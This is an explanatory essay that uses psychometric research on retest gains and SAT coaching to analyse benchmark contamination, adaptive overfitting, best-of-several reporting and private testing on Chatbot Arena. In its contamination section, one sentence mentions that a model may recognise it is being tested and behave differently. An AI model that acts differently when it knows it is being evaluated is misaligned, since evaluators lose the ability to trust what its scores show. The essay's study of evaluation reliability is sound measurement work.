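# Practice effects and test coaching as a guide to benchmark contamination in AI

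## What a test score is supposed to measure

Psychometrics is the science of measuring knowledge, skill, personality and other attributes that nobody can observe directly, mostly through tests. A practice effect, which psychometricians also call a retest effect, is the rise in score when people retake the same test, or take a similar one, without instruction in between. Test coaching is instruction aimed at raising the score on a particular test, such as the SAT, which many American colleges use in admissions. After practice or coaching, a higher score may mean that the test taker has become more able, or only more familiar with the test.

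AI developers measure their systems with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The questions often end up in the systems' training data, which AI researchers call contamination. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, whereas users want to know whether a system can do mathematics and care little about its score on any one mathematics benchmark. Psychometricians have studied this gap between score and ability for much longer, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

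### Items, forms and constructs

An item is one question or task. A form is one particular set of items that people take as a test, so a test maker who writes new questions for the next sitting has made a new form of the same test. The construct is the ability or trait that the test maker wants to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe the construct directly, so a statement about a test taker's mathematical reasoning is an inference from answers to a few dozen or a few hundred items, out of the far larger number that the test maker could have written.

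Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to AI in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. The model corresponds to the test taker, its capability to the construct, the benchmark to the test, and the researcher's claim about the model to the inference. They write that medical licensing exams serve as a proxy for human candidates' readiness to practise because the exams' makers have refined them over decades of observing those candidates. They see no compelling reason to assume that the same exams serve that purpose for a language model.

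### True score and random error

Classical test theory, the usual starting point in psychometrics, splits an observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score and E is random error. A lucky guess raises E, a bad night's sleep lowers it, and over many testings it averages zero. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the expected value of the observed score over replications of the measurement procedure. This is the average a person would get from taking endless parallel forms (different sets of items, equally difficult, that measure the same construct equally well), if no sitting affected the next. Despite the name, Lee and Harris expressly rule out the "platonic" reading, in which the true score is what the test maker set out to measure. Because the true score is only a long-run average, anything that consistently raises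 a person's scores raises it too.

Reliability, as Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, explains it, is the extent to which scores stay consistent across occasions, editions of the test, or raters. In the classical model it has an exact form, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error, E. It equals the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of (1 − reliability). If scores have a standard deviation of 100 and a reliability of 0.91, the standard error is 100 × √0.09, or 30 points.

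These figures depend on what the investigator allows to vary between replications. Lee and Harris give the example of someone who wants to know how stable a ranking of applicants would be with different questions on a different day, but who computes a coefficient from a single sitting. That coefficient can't reflect day-to-day variation, so it will probably make the ranking look more stable than it is.

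For a percentage score there is a shortcut that needs no reliability coefficient. If the items are an independent random sample from a large stock of similar items, and a test taker answers a proportion p of n items correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that answers 70% of 500 items correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 66% to 74%. On 50 items, the standard error would be 6.5 points. A lead of one or two points on a benchmark of ordinary length can easily be noise. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

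### The size of a difference

Human studies of practice and coaching use tests with different scales, so researchers convert the gains to a common unit, the effect size d. It is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Each section of the SAT, for example, has a scale from 200 to 800. According to College Board's *2025 SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report* (2025), the standard deviation for the class of 2025 was 121 in reading and writing and 126 in mathematics, so a gain of 10 points in either section is about d = 0.08. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of d = 0.1 moves a student from the middle of the group to the 54th percentile, and a gain of d = 0.5 moves the same student to the 69th.

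This unit does not suit AI well. It assumes a population with a meaningful spread, and Kearns doubts that language models form one. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, the set of models in use changes quickly, and a model's size explains much of its score on most tasks, which has no parallel among people. AI researchers usually report gains in percentage points instead. These cannot be converted to d at a fixed rate, because the same five-point gain could be a large d if the models' scores are close together and a small d if they are spread out.

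### Construct validity

A reliable test gives consistent scores, and validity concerns whether those scores mean what people take them to mean. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), treats validity as how well theory and evidence support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation and its use rather than to the test itself. Construct validity, which matters most here, concerns whether a score can be interpreted as a measure of the construct, and researchers have formal ways of testing it.

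In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick named two major threats to validity and thought both were present in every assessment.

Construct-irrelevant variance is a difference in scores caused by something other than the construct. If a mathematics test uses long, wordy problems, students who calculate well but read poorly will lose marks because of their reading. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test fails to cover important parts of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest that bars calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made only of AIME problems would not test calculation with large or awkward numbers.

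Irrelevant variance can lower or raise a score. Messick called the first case irrelevant difficulty, as with the poor readers, and the second irrelevant easiness, in which something outside the construct helps a test taker answer correctly. One of his examples of easiness is familiar material. A musician will get an "invalidly high" score if a sight-reading test happens to use a piece they have already practiced thoroughly.

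Messick admitted that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers counted it as part of a broader construct they called mathematical power. Benchmarks raise the same question. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of them require answers in a specific structured format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. Someone measuring mathematical reasoning should treat skill with the format as irrelevant, though it may be very important to someone who wants to connect the model to other software.

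### How language models learn and how benchmarks score them

A language model is a large neural network that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides its training into two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text from books, articles and websites, and its parameters, typically billions of numbers, are adjusted to improve the predictions. In post-training, developers train the model on smaller collections of annotated examples or on people's judgements of its answers, so that it follows instructions or does well at particular tasks. Many developers also give the model large numbers of problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever led to correct solutions. Some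 of these problems closely resemble benchmark items.

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it doesn't gain practice from answering a benchmark the way a student does from sitting an exam. The exception is when a developer adds the questions to a later round of training. Models therefore become familiar with a test mainly through their training data.

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to give short answers to word problems. The metric is exact match, the percentage of answers that agree with the key. Small choices about the set-up can change that percentage. GSM8K's makers knew that arithmetic slips could obscure the reasoning they wanted to measure, so they gave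 their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have preferred the benchmark itself to include this remedy, since otherwise one laboratory may test with a calculator and another without. Scores also vary between runs because a model usually generates text by sampling from its probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this error, but not the error that comes from which items the benchmark's makers happened to choose.

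Contamination occurs when benchmark items, their answers or close variants are in a model's training data or available to the model during the test, for example through a search tool that can find the answer key online. Benchmark makers often publish their items on the web, developers collect web data for pretraining, and Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. Some items were public before the benchmark existed, since 38.2% of the benchmarks in the review drew on human exams and other existing sources. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, but this is a separate problem that can arise even when every item is new.

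### Why a score goes up

When a person or a model does better than before, several things may have happened, often at once.

| Source of the rise | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| More ability | The student has learned algebra and can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem | Better or longer training has produced a model that can do the same |
| Familiarity with the format | The student knows the instructions and the timing, and when a guess pays | The training data contain many examples with the same layout and style of answer |
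| Practice on the task type | The student has drilled the kinds of problem that the test favours | The developer has trained on thousands of problems resembling the benchmark's |
| Knowledge of particular items | The student has seen the questions or the key | The items, or close variants, are in the training data or within reach of a search |
| Chance or selection | The student guessed luckily, or reports the best of several sittings | One run went well, or the developer reports the best of several versions |

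The line between ability and practice on the task type is the hardest to draw. A student who works through two hundred problems about trains and travel times also learns some algebra. Most people would call the improvement ability if it extended to problems about mixtures and interest rates, but not if it stopped at trains. The same difficulty arises with models on a larger scale. Bean and colleagues add that a whole field can drift into this kind of practice, because researchers who compete on a popular benchmark keep the techniques that suit it. Over time, their methods can fit the benchmark too closely even if no model has trained on its items.

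It is easy to underestimate how much publishing only the best result can inflate a score. Suppose a developer has ten equally able versions of a model, and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will on average be about 3 points above the versions' common true score, so a developer who publishes only that score will be reporting an improvement that didn't happen. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting by commercial developers has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

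Testing the chosen version again would tend to expose a gain due to luck, which is unlikely to recur, but a gain from familiarity would repeat. The score can be written as X = A + F + E, where A is what the test taker's ability alone would earn, F is what familiarity adds, and E is random error. Over many replications E averages out but A and F remain, so the classical true score is T = A + F.

Familiarity with a test can raise its reliability while making its scores a worse guide to ability. Suppose the variance of A is 80, the variance of E is 20, and familiarity plays no part. Reliability is then 80/100, or 0.80. If some test takers become familiar with the test and others do not, independently of their ability, so that F has a variance of 20, reliability rises to 100/120, or 0.83. If familiarity instead gives everybody the same five points, the average rises but reliability does not change.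 Messick called irrelevant variance like that of F "excess reliable variance", and Lee and Harris note that classical estimates of reliability rarely take construct-irrelevant variance into account. A test can therefore have a high reliability coefficient and still show score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the construct.

How much of F remains in the true score depends on what stays the same across replications. If every replication reuses the same items, memorised answers help each time and count fully towards the true score. If each replication draws new items, memorised answers mostly stop helping, but skill with the format still helps as long as the format stays the same.

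## Score gains from taking the same test again

Psychologists measure the effect of familiarity most directly by testing people twice with no teaching in between. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) is a meta-analysis that pooled 50 studies of practice on cognitive ability tests, covering 134,436 participants in 107 samples. Scores rose by an average of d = 0.26 after correction for sampling and measurement error. That gain would move someone from the 50th to the 60th percentile, or add about 32 points on one section of the SAT. Some samples also received coaching and gained more, so practice alone probably accounts for slightly less than 0.26.

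Later sittings add less to scores. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, analysed 122 studies with 153,185 participants over up to four sittings and found that scores stopped rising after the third. This plateau is less certain than the initial gain, because few researchers test the same people so often. For working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while processing it), Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*, found 95 samples with two sittings but only 16 with four. The gain from the first sitting to the second was 0.28, similar to the gain for other abilities, but scores kept rising until the fourth. Speed may take even longer to level off. Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018), in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, analysed 36 studies with 21,810 participants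 and found that people were still getting faster at the fourth sitting.

### Identical and alternate forms

People who retake the identical form of a test may remember particular items and the answers they worked out. An alternate form, with new items of the same kind and difficulty, removes that help but leaves everything else they picked up at the first sitting. The difference between the score gains on the identical and alternate forms therefore estimates how much remembering items raises scores.

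Scharfen and colleagues report in their paper on speed that the gain from the first sitting to the second ranged from 0.23 to 0.42 across four meta-analyses. The ends of that range match two averages in the oldest of the four, by Kulik, Kulik and Bangert (1984), which found a gain of 0.42 for identical forms and 0.23 for alternate forms. On those figures, memory for items accounts for 0.19 of the 0.42 gain on an identical test, or a little under half.

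The split is rough and could be wrong in either direction. Some alternate items differ from the originals only in surface details, so a remembered solution still works, and the subtraction leaves that gain out of the memory share. But recognising an old item may also calm people or remind them of a useful strategy, and the subtraction includes that gain in the memory share. The two averages also come largely from different studies, which used different tests and different people.

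Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008), in *Implications of Short-Term Retest Effects for the Interpretation of Longitudinal Change*, gave two groups of adults the same 16 kinds of test twice, about a week apart. At the second session, one group of 205 got different versions and another group of 227 got identical ones. Identical versions generally produced larger gains on tests of reasoning and memory. On most tests of speed and spatial ability the gains were about the same, and on one spatial test the group with new items gained more. This pattern makes sense if remembering items helps most when their answers are worth remembering. A speed test consists of many easy items, so remembering a few of them saves little time.

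Seeing an item does not help much if the test taker never learns the answer. Zhou and Cao (2020), in *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?*, studied people who retook a licensing examination. Those who happened to get the same form twice tended to gain more than those who got a new one, but over a third of the same-form group's responses were wrong both times.

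The largest single source on practice without repeated items is Wing's *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items* (1980), which used data from 66,303 applicants for US federal jobs. Each applicant took tests of five abilities plus an unscored extra part, which for randomly chosen groups was an alternate form of one of the five tests. Scores rose on the second form, and still did when later sittings reversed the order of the forms, so an easier second form could not alone explain the gain. Wing estimated that practice on all five parts would add almost 5 points to the total score, about three-quarters of its standard error of measurement. The total's reliability was in the low 0.90s, so this gain is roughly d = 0.2, close to the 1984 average for alternate forms.

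### Task, age and interval

Wing's applicants gained most on items built to fixed rules, such as letter series and geometric analogies, less on arithmetic, and least on vocabulary, reading and general judgement. A rule that solves one letter series may solve the next, but knowing one word rarely helps with another. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob also found almost no gain on vocabulary. The two studies disagree about reasoning. With new items, Salthouse and Tucker-Drob found only small gains on reasoning tests and much larger ones on spatial and speed tests. Wing's applicants took both forms within a few hours, while participants in the other study usually waited several days, which may explain part of the difference.

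A more recent experiment by Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, whose abstract appears in the blog post *Research Alert* (2025), compared four types of mental operation over three sessions with 203 people. Memory scores improved most with retesting and creativity scores least, with processing speed and processing capacity (roughly, reasoning) in between. Overall scores rose by about 10.45 IQ points per session, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. This is more than double the average in the large meta-analyses, but one sample taking one set of tests is not enough evidence to revise that average. The steady rise is consistent with the plateau that Scharfen, Peters and Holling found, which begins at the third session, where this experiment ended. People also improved at much the same rate whatever their initial ability. If that holds elsewhere, giving everyone a second sitting raises all their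 scores and mostly preserves their ranking.

Older people usually gain less from retaking a test. Calamia, Markon and Tranel (2012), in *Scoring Higher the Second Time Around*, compiled nearly 1,600 effect sizes from tests that clinicians use to assess brain function, and found that the change in score often varied with age, the time between sittings, the use of alternate forms and the person's diagnosis. Practice gains can do harm in a clinic because they can make a patient whose memory is failing seem stable.

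Practice gains fade slowly. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob found no relation between the size of the gain and the time between tests when people retested within about ten days. They cite earlier studies that still detected gains five and twelve years after the first test. In their working-memory paper, Scharfen and colleagues report estimates from about two to thirteen years for the effect to disappear. Few people could remember individual test items for a decade, so gains that last that long probably come from something more general.

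### Why people score higher the second time

Many researchers follow Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007) in giving three possible explanations for a higher score on a retest, which Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019) set out in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*. The ability itself may have grown, though showing this requires evidence from outside the test. People may have learned things that help only on this test, including remembered items and tricks such as ruling out wrong options instead of solving the problem. Or something that held them back at first, such as anxiety or confusion about the instructions, may have eased. Knowledge specific to the test makes the second score a less valid measure of the ability than the first, while a drop in anxiety or confusion makes it a more valid one.

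Fehringer (2023), in *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking*, studied how strategies develop during a single sitting. The 141 participants solved sets of spatial puzzles that looked different but could all be solved by the same method. Each puzzle appeared only once, so nobody could reuse a remembered answer. Accuracy still rose from the beginning of a set to its end. Eye-tracking showed that people learned to look at the relevant parts of the figure, and they also became quicker and more confident. Strategy and familiarity can evidently raise scores without item memory.

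Anxiety seems to affect scores mainly at the start. Jendryczko and colleagues had people take a figural matrices test, which involves working out the missing piece of a pattern, seven times, and modelled how much anxiety lowered performance each time. Its influence fell substantially at the second sitting, which also brought the largest gain. They found no sign of it from the third sitting on, yet scores kept rising until the fourth. Lower anxiety can therefore explain part of the early gain, but not the later gains.

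### The developer as the learner

A language model does not learn from taking a test because its parameters are fixed, but its developer learns from each version's score, changes something and tests the next version.

Some of what a developer learns from repeated testing is harmless. A developer may discover that a correct answer earned no marks because the model wrote it in the wrong format, and fixing the format is much like explaining the instructions to a confused student. But the developer will also keep any change that raises the score, and some changes do so only because they suit those particular items. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. Unlike ordinary contamination, it can occur without any item entering the training data, because the scores alone contain enough information about the answers to produce misleading gains.

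In an extreme case, a contestant who knows nothing submits 101 sheets of random answers to a contest with 500 yes-or-no questions and a secret key. Each sheet scores close to 50%. Whenever one scores below half, the contestant reverses all its answers, which puts it above half. The sheets now beat chance by about 1.8 percentage points on average. For the final entry, the contestant takes a majority vote of the 101 sheets on each question. The random choices largely cancel out while the slight lean towards the key accumulates, so the final entry scores about 64%. On 500 new questions, the same voting would score 50%.

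Computer scientists have designed ways to ration this information. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, the algorithm compares the average results on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals very little about the held-out items. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. The protection eventually runs out, because each overfitted hypothesis that the algorithm catches uses up some of it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains that the number of such hypotheses the algorithm can handle grows with the square of the size of the held-out set.

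In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a remedy for competitions, a leaderboard that shows a contestant a new score only when a submission beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The contestant with the random sheets would learn almost nothing, since hardly any sheet would clear the margin. Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when contestants adapt to it, and it also worked well on real submissions from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests. It is weaker against someone who enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed is roughly proportional to M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts and ε is the error the organiser will tolerate. Doubling the accounts therefore doubles the items needed, and halving the error multiplies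 them by eight.

Both remedies require someone to keep the answers private and control every query. A developer who has downloaded a public benchmark can test as many versions of a model on it as the computing budget allows, without disclosing how many.

### How large the effect usually is

The contestant with the random sheets was trying to extract the answer key, but ordinary model development has produced much less overfitting than the theory allows. Kaggle scores contestants on one part of the held-out data during a contest and ranks them on another part at the end, so a large drop between the two would reveal adaptive overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues examined many such contests in 2019, before language models dominated the field, and found little adaptive overfitting.

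Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested the effect of choosing hyperparameters by test score. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. Good practice is to choose them on a separate validation set and use the test set only for the final score. The researchers trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks of images and text. In each run they trained 30 versions with different settings, picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, and compared the two on the test set.

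Choosing a model version by its test-set score gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark, sometimes after comparing only three versions, but the advantage was usually small. It made no difference in 48.3% of runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, almost always because choosing without the test set led to the same version. On MRPC, a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it made no difference in only 12.9% of runs. Across three of the benchmarks, the average advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of 24 combinations of benchmark and model design. Rankings barely changed when every model's version was chosen on the test set.

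Fregonara and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers tune on the test set openly instead of hiding it. That seems reasonable if all competitors do so to the same extent, but a developer gains an unfair advantage if its rivals don't. The experiment also covers a mild form of the problem. Its versions were drawn at random, whereas a developer studies each score before deciding what to try next. Its largest language model had about 142 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

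Users of finished models can overfit too, by searching for the prompt that scores best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this a winner's curse, because the winning prompt tends to score better on the items used to choose it than on new ones. In their remedy, SIREN, the evaluator freezes a shortlist of prompts after the search and takes a set of items that the search never used. The evaluator repeatedly splits these items in two, using one part to decide how much weight to give each prompt and the other to score the weighted result, and then averages over the splits. In trials with eleven models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, SIREN sometimes changed the conclusion about whether the tuned prompt was better than the default.

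### The best of ten versions

A developer who learns nothing from one version to the next can still gain by publishing only the highest score, as in the earlier case of ten equally able versions. Suppose each version would answer 70% of all possible items correctly and the test has 500 items, so the standard error is 2.05 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the centre, so the best version's expected score is 70 + 1.54 × 2.05, or about 73.2%.

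That calculation assumes that the versions' errors are independent, as if each version had taken its own random set of 500 items. In practice, all ten take the same test. If the items happen to be easy, every version's score goes up, which doesn't help the developer tell the versions apart. Versions of the same model also tend to get the same items right, and only the items on which they differ can distinguish them.

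The size of the correction depends on how often one version answers an item correctly and the other doesn't. Independent versions with 70% accuracy differ in this way on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of items. If two versions differ on a share q of items instead, the expected excess is multiplied by √(q/0.42). For versions that differ on 10% of items, this factor is 0.49, and the 3-point gain becomes about 1.5 points.

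| Versions tested | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, versions differ on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |

Fregonara and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the modest overfitting that researchers usually find: models trained for the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct attempts than versions. People's scores stop rising after a few sittings, but the table shows that the best score in a growing collection of versions keeps rising, though ever more slowly. Real versions do differ in ability, so part of the best version's lead will usually be genuine.

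### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The larger, independent figures are closer to the truth on Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Each version gets different questions, opponents and voters, so much less of the chance variation in their ratings is shared. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by secretly entering the same model twice. The two copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, but a developer free to choose could have published the higher rating. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

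Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let a few companies test versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. They couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't say how much any company gained. Their simulations also leave the size of the gain unclear, giving about 100 rating points for ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 for twenty in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their view of their rivals. They recommended that the Arena publish every score and cap the number of private versions, suggesting three at a time.

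Private testing also helps developers in a way that is closer to ordinary practice, because each version they enter collects more of the questions that Arena users ask. In their own trial, Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of prompts with one version and 19.4% with three. A developer can train its next model on these questions. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same data brought only limited improvement on other tasks.

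## Coaching: how much it raises scores and how that was measured

People who retake a test on their own keep whatever they happened to learn from the first sitting. A coach tries to teach them more. Some coaching makes students better at the subject, some makes them better only at the test, and much of it is hard to classify.

### What a coach can teach

Test-taking tricks are easy to classify because they raise students' scores without teaching them any more mathematics. A coach may show students how to rule out implausible options, when to guess, or how to solve an equation by trying each of the listed answers.

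A student who learns algebra, by contrast, has clearly gained in the construct as well as the score. Some coaching teaches the subject itself. Briggs (2002), in *SAT Coaching, Bias and Causal Inference*, reviewed 32 studies of SAT coaching. In the oldest, from 1953, Dyer found that mathematics coaching raised scores more for boys who weren't taking a mathematics course, and concluded that it might substitute for the missing lessons.

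Practice on the tested task types falls between the two, as with the student who drilled problems about trains and picked up some algebra. Psychologists have disagreed about which kinds of coaching threaten a test's validity. According to Briggs, Messick thought only tricks did. Cole thought tricks shouldn't work on a well-made test, and worried more about teaching content that appears on the test but is unrelated to the reasoning it is meant to measure.

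One way to settle the matter is to test whether coached students also do better at something the course did not cover. Briggs knew of no SAT coaching study that had set out to test this. The nearest evidence in his review is Marron's 1965 study of military preparatory schools, where students gained 58 verbal and 79 mathematics points after roughly 300 hours of instruction. They then did worse at the military academy than their SAT scores predicted. Marron had no control group, but score inflation would produce this kind of shortfall.

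### Why a raw gain overstates the effect

Around 2002, companies such as Kaplan and The Princeton Review charged about $800 for 30 to 40 hours of SAT instruction. They claimed that their courses raised scores by an average of 100 to 140 points on the two sections combined, while most published research put the effect at 20 to 30 points. Much of the gap arises because the companies reported students' entire gains, while the researchers estimated how much larger those gains were than they would have been without the course. Powers (1993), in *Coaching for the SAT*, listed confusing the two as a common misconception about coaching.

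Briggs's earlier analysis of a national survey, *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, lets us estimate the difference. About 3,500 students in the survey had taken the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, and later the SAT. Their combined scores rose by an average of 60 points. The 16% who had taken a commercial course gained 30 points more than the others, so they must have gained about 85 points and the rest about 55. Those 55 points are ordinary growth from practice and another year of school.

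Coaching accounts for only part of the other 30 points, because the students who chose to take a course differed from those who did not. They were wealthier, studied for longer outside school, got more encouragement from their parents and made more use of books and private tutors. When Briggs adjusted for such differences, the estimate fell to 21 points, 15 in mathematics and 6 in verbal. A company that advertised its students' average gain of 85 points would have claimed about four times the estimated effect of coaching.

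An adjustment like this removes only the differences that somebody has measured. Briggs's equation has the form

score = b₀ + b₁ × coaching + b₂ × earlier score + … + error

where coaching is 1 for a coached student and 0 for anyone else, and b₁ is the effect of the course. Suppose that determination, which the survey measured only indirectly, adds 20 points to the score per standard deviation. Suppose also that coached students have half a standard deviation more of it than uncoached students who look the same on every other variable. The estimate of b₁ will then be 20 × 0.5 = 10 points too high. It would be too low if the students who signed up were mainly those with some hidden disadvantage.

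### Fifty years of comparison groups

Messick (1980), in *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT*, found that coached students in the studies of the 1950s and 1960s, plus two later ones, gained about 9 points more in verbal and 13 more in mathematics than control groups. The standard deviation is 100, so these are effects of d = 0.09 and 0.13.

The measured effect of coaching depends heavily on the comparison group. In a 1955 study by French, mathematics coaching at one school appeared to raise scores by 18 points when compared with one uncoached school, but by 6 points when compared with another. In 1983, DerSimonian and Laird showed that studies comparing coached students' gains with national norms generally found effects four to five times as large as studies that matched students or assigned them at random. The matched and randomized studies put the effect at about 10 points. National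 norms describe everyone who takes the test, and students who enrol in a coaching course are not typical of that group.

The most contentious data came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which began investigating the coaching companies' advertising in 1976. It subpoenaed enrolment records from companies in New York and drew a control group at random from high schools in the same area. Its Boston office reported effects as large as 55 verbal and 40 mathematics points at Kaplan, but had not allowed for obvious differences in family background and academic record between coached and uncoached students. When the agency's consumer bureau adjusted for these differences, the effect at Kaplan fell to between 20 and 30 points a section. At a second company, whose course lasted 24 hours compared with Kaplan's 40, the effect was negligible.

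Messick objected that even the lower figures mixed the effects of coaching with self-selection. Rock, a researcher at ETS, which develops the SAT, checked for this using students who had taken the PSAT once and the SAT twice, with the course falling between the two SATs. Before the course, their verbal scores had already been rising faster than those of the controls. If that faster growth would have continued without coaching, it explains part of their later lead. Adjusting for it reduced the estimated verbal effect to about 11 points according to Messick, or 17 according to Briggs, and left the mathematics effect at about 30.

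Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, used a national survey of more than 4,000 test takers, about 500 of whom had attended coaching outside school. They applied several statistical methods to correct for differences between students who chose coaching and those who didn't. According to Briggs, every method gave a combined effect between 22 and 34 points. Only 63% of the students approached for the survey replied, and the College Board, which owns the test, paid for it. But Briggs, who had no ties to the testers or the coaches, reached almost the same estimate.

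The agreement is less secure than it looks. In his dissertation, Briggs also tried the Heckman model, which adds a second equation for the decision to take a course and allows an unmeasured trait to affect both the decision and the score. The two most plausible versions gave a combined effect of about 60 points, twice his estimate from ordinary regression. But the result changed a lot when he made small changes to the variables that predicted the decision, so it is weak support for the higher figure.

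Random assignment avoids the problem in principle, since chance decides who gets the course. *Meta-Analysis* (Briggs, 2005) reports median effects of 12 points in mathematics and 14 in verbal for the randomised studies. These experiments are hard to run well. Researchers are reluctant to deny anyone a useful course, so they often promise it to the control group for later. Those students then have little reason to try hard on a practice test that doesn't count. Many students also drop out. In one San Francisco trial, only 23 of the 39 students in the coached group and 12 of the 29 in the waiting group stayed to the end. The apparent verbal effect of 121 points in that trial was due more to which students stayed than to the course.

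### Larger estimates

Not everyone accepts the small figures. *Redux*, by FairTest, an American group critical of standardised tests, describes a course run by Jack Kaplan, a mathematics professor. Over six summers, his 34 students raised their mathematics scores by an average of 78 points, compared with 15 in a control group, an effect of 63 points.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. Individual gains in Briggs's national data had a standard deviation of about 50 points, so an average over 34 students would have a standard error of about 9. But the two groups may not have been alike, since Kaplan's students had sought him out. He also found that students with low first scores improved most. That would happen to some extent without any coaching, because a low first score is partly due to bad luck that is unlikely to recur. Still, an average over all commercial courses can't rule out a few very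 good ones, and Kaplan's may well have been better than most, since it combined 20 hours of teaching with 7 to 12 hours of individual tutoring.

In *Systematic reviews of the effects of preparatory courses on university entrance examinations*, Montgomery and Lilly (2012) also found larger gains, 23.5 points in verbal and 32.7 in mathematics, from ten experimental studies. Courses of more than eight hours raised mathematics scores more than shorter ones did. Together, the verbal and mathematics gains are still only about half of what the companies advertised.

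### Which part of a course does the work

Researchers know much less about which kind of teaching raises scores. In a 1990 meta-analysis of 70 SAT results, Becker estimated that courses with practice on test items added 23.5 points more than courses without it. Briggs checked the underlying studies and found that 68 of the 70 results came from courses that included such practice. The estimate depended heavily on a single study of a speed-reading course for university freshmen.

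In *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests*, Hao, Baird and colleagues (2025) pooled 28 experimental and quasi-experimental studies of tests including college admission tests such as the SAT and ACT and English-language tests such as IELTS. The average effect was g = 0.26 (g is d corrected for small samples), with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.42. For college admission tests, the effect was only 0.14 and could have been due to chance. For the other tests, it was 0.41.

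Preparation courses seem to vary widely in how well they work. Hao and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.37. If those effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of courses do nothing or lower scores, and another quarter raise scores by half a standard deviation or more.

Courses that were limited to the subject of the test, or drilled its content and format, raised scores by about a third of a standard deviation, while broad teaching of general skills had no detectable effect. Courses that taught test-taking skills had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for courses that didn't. Four of the studies also gave students a different test in a similar field, and the effect on that test was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

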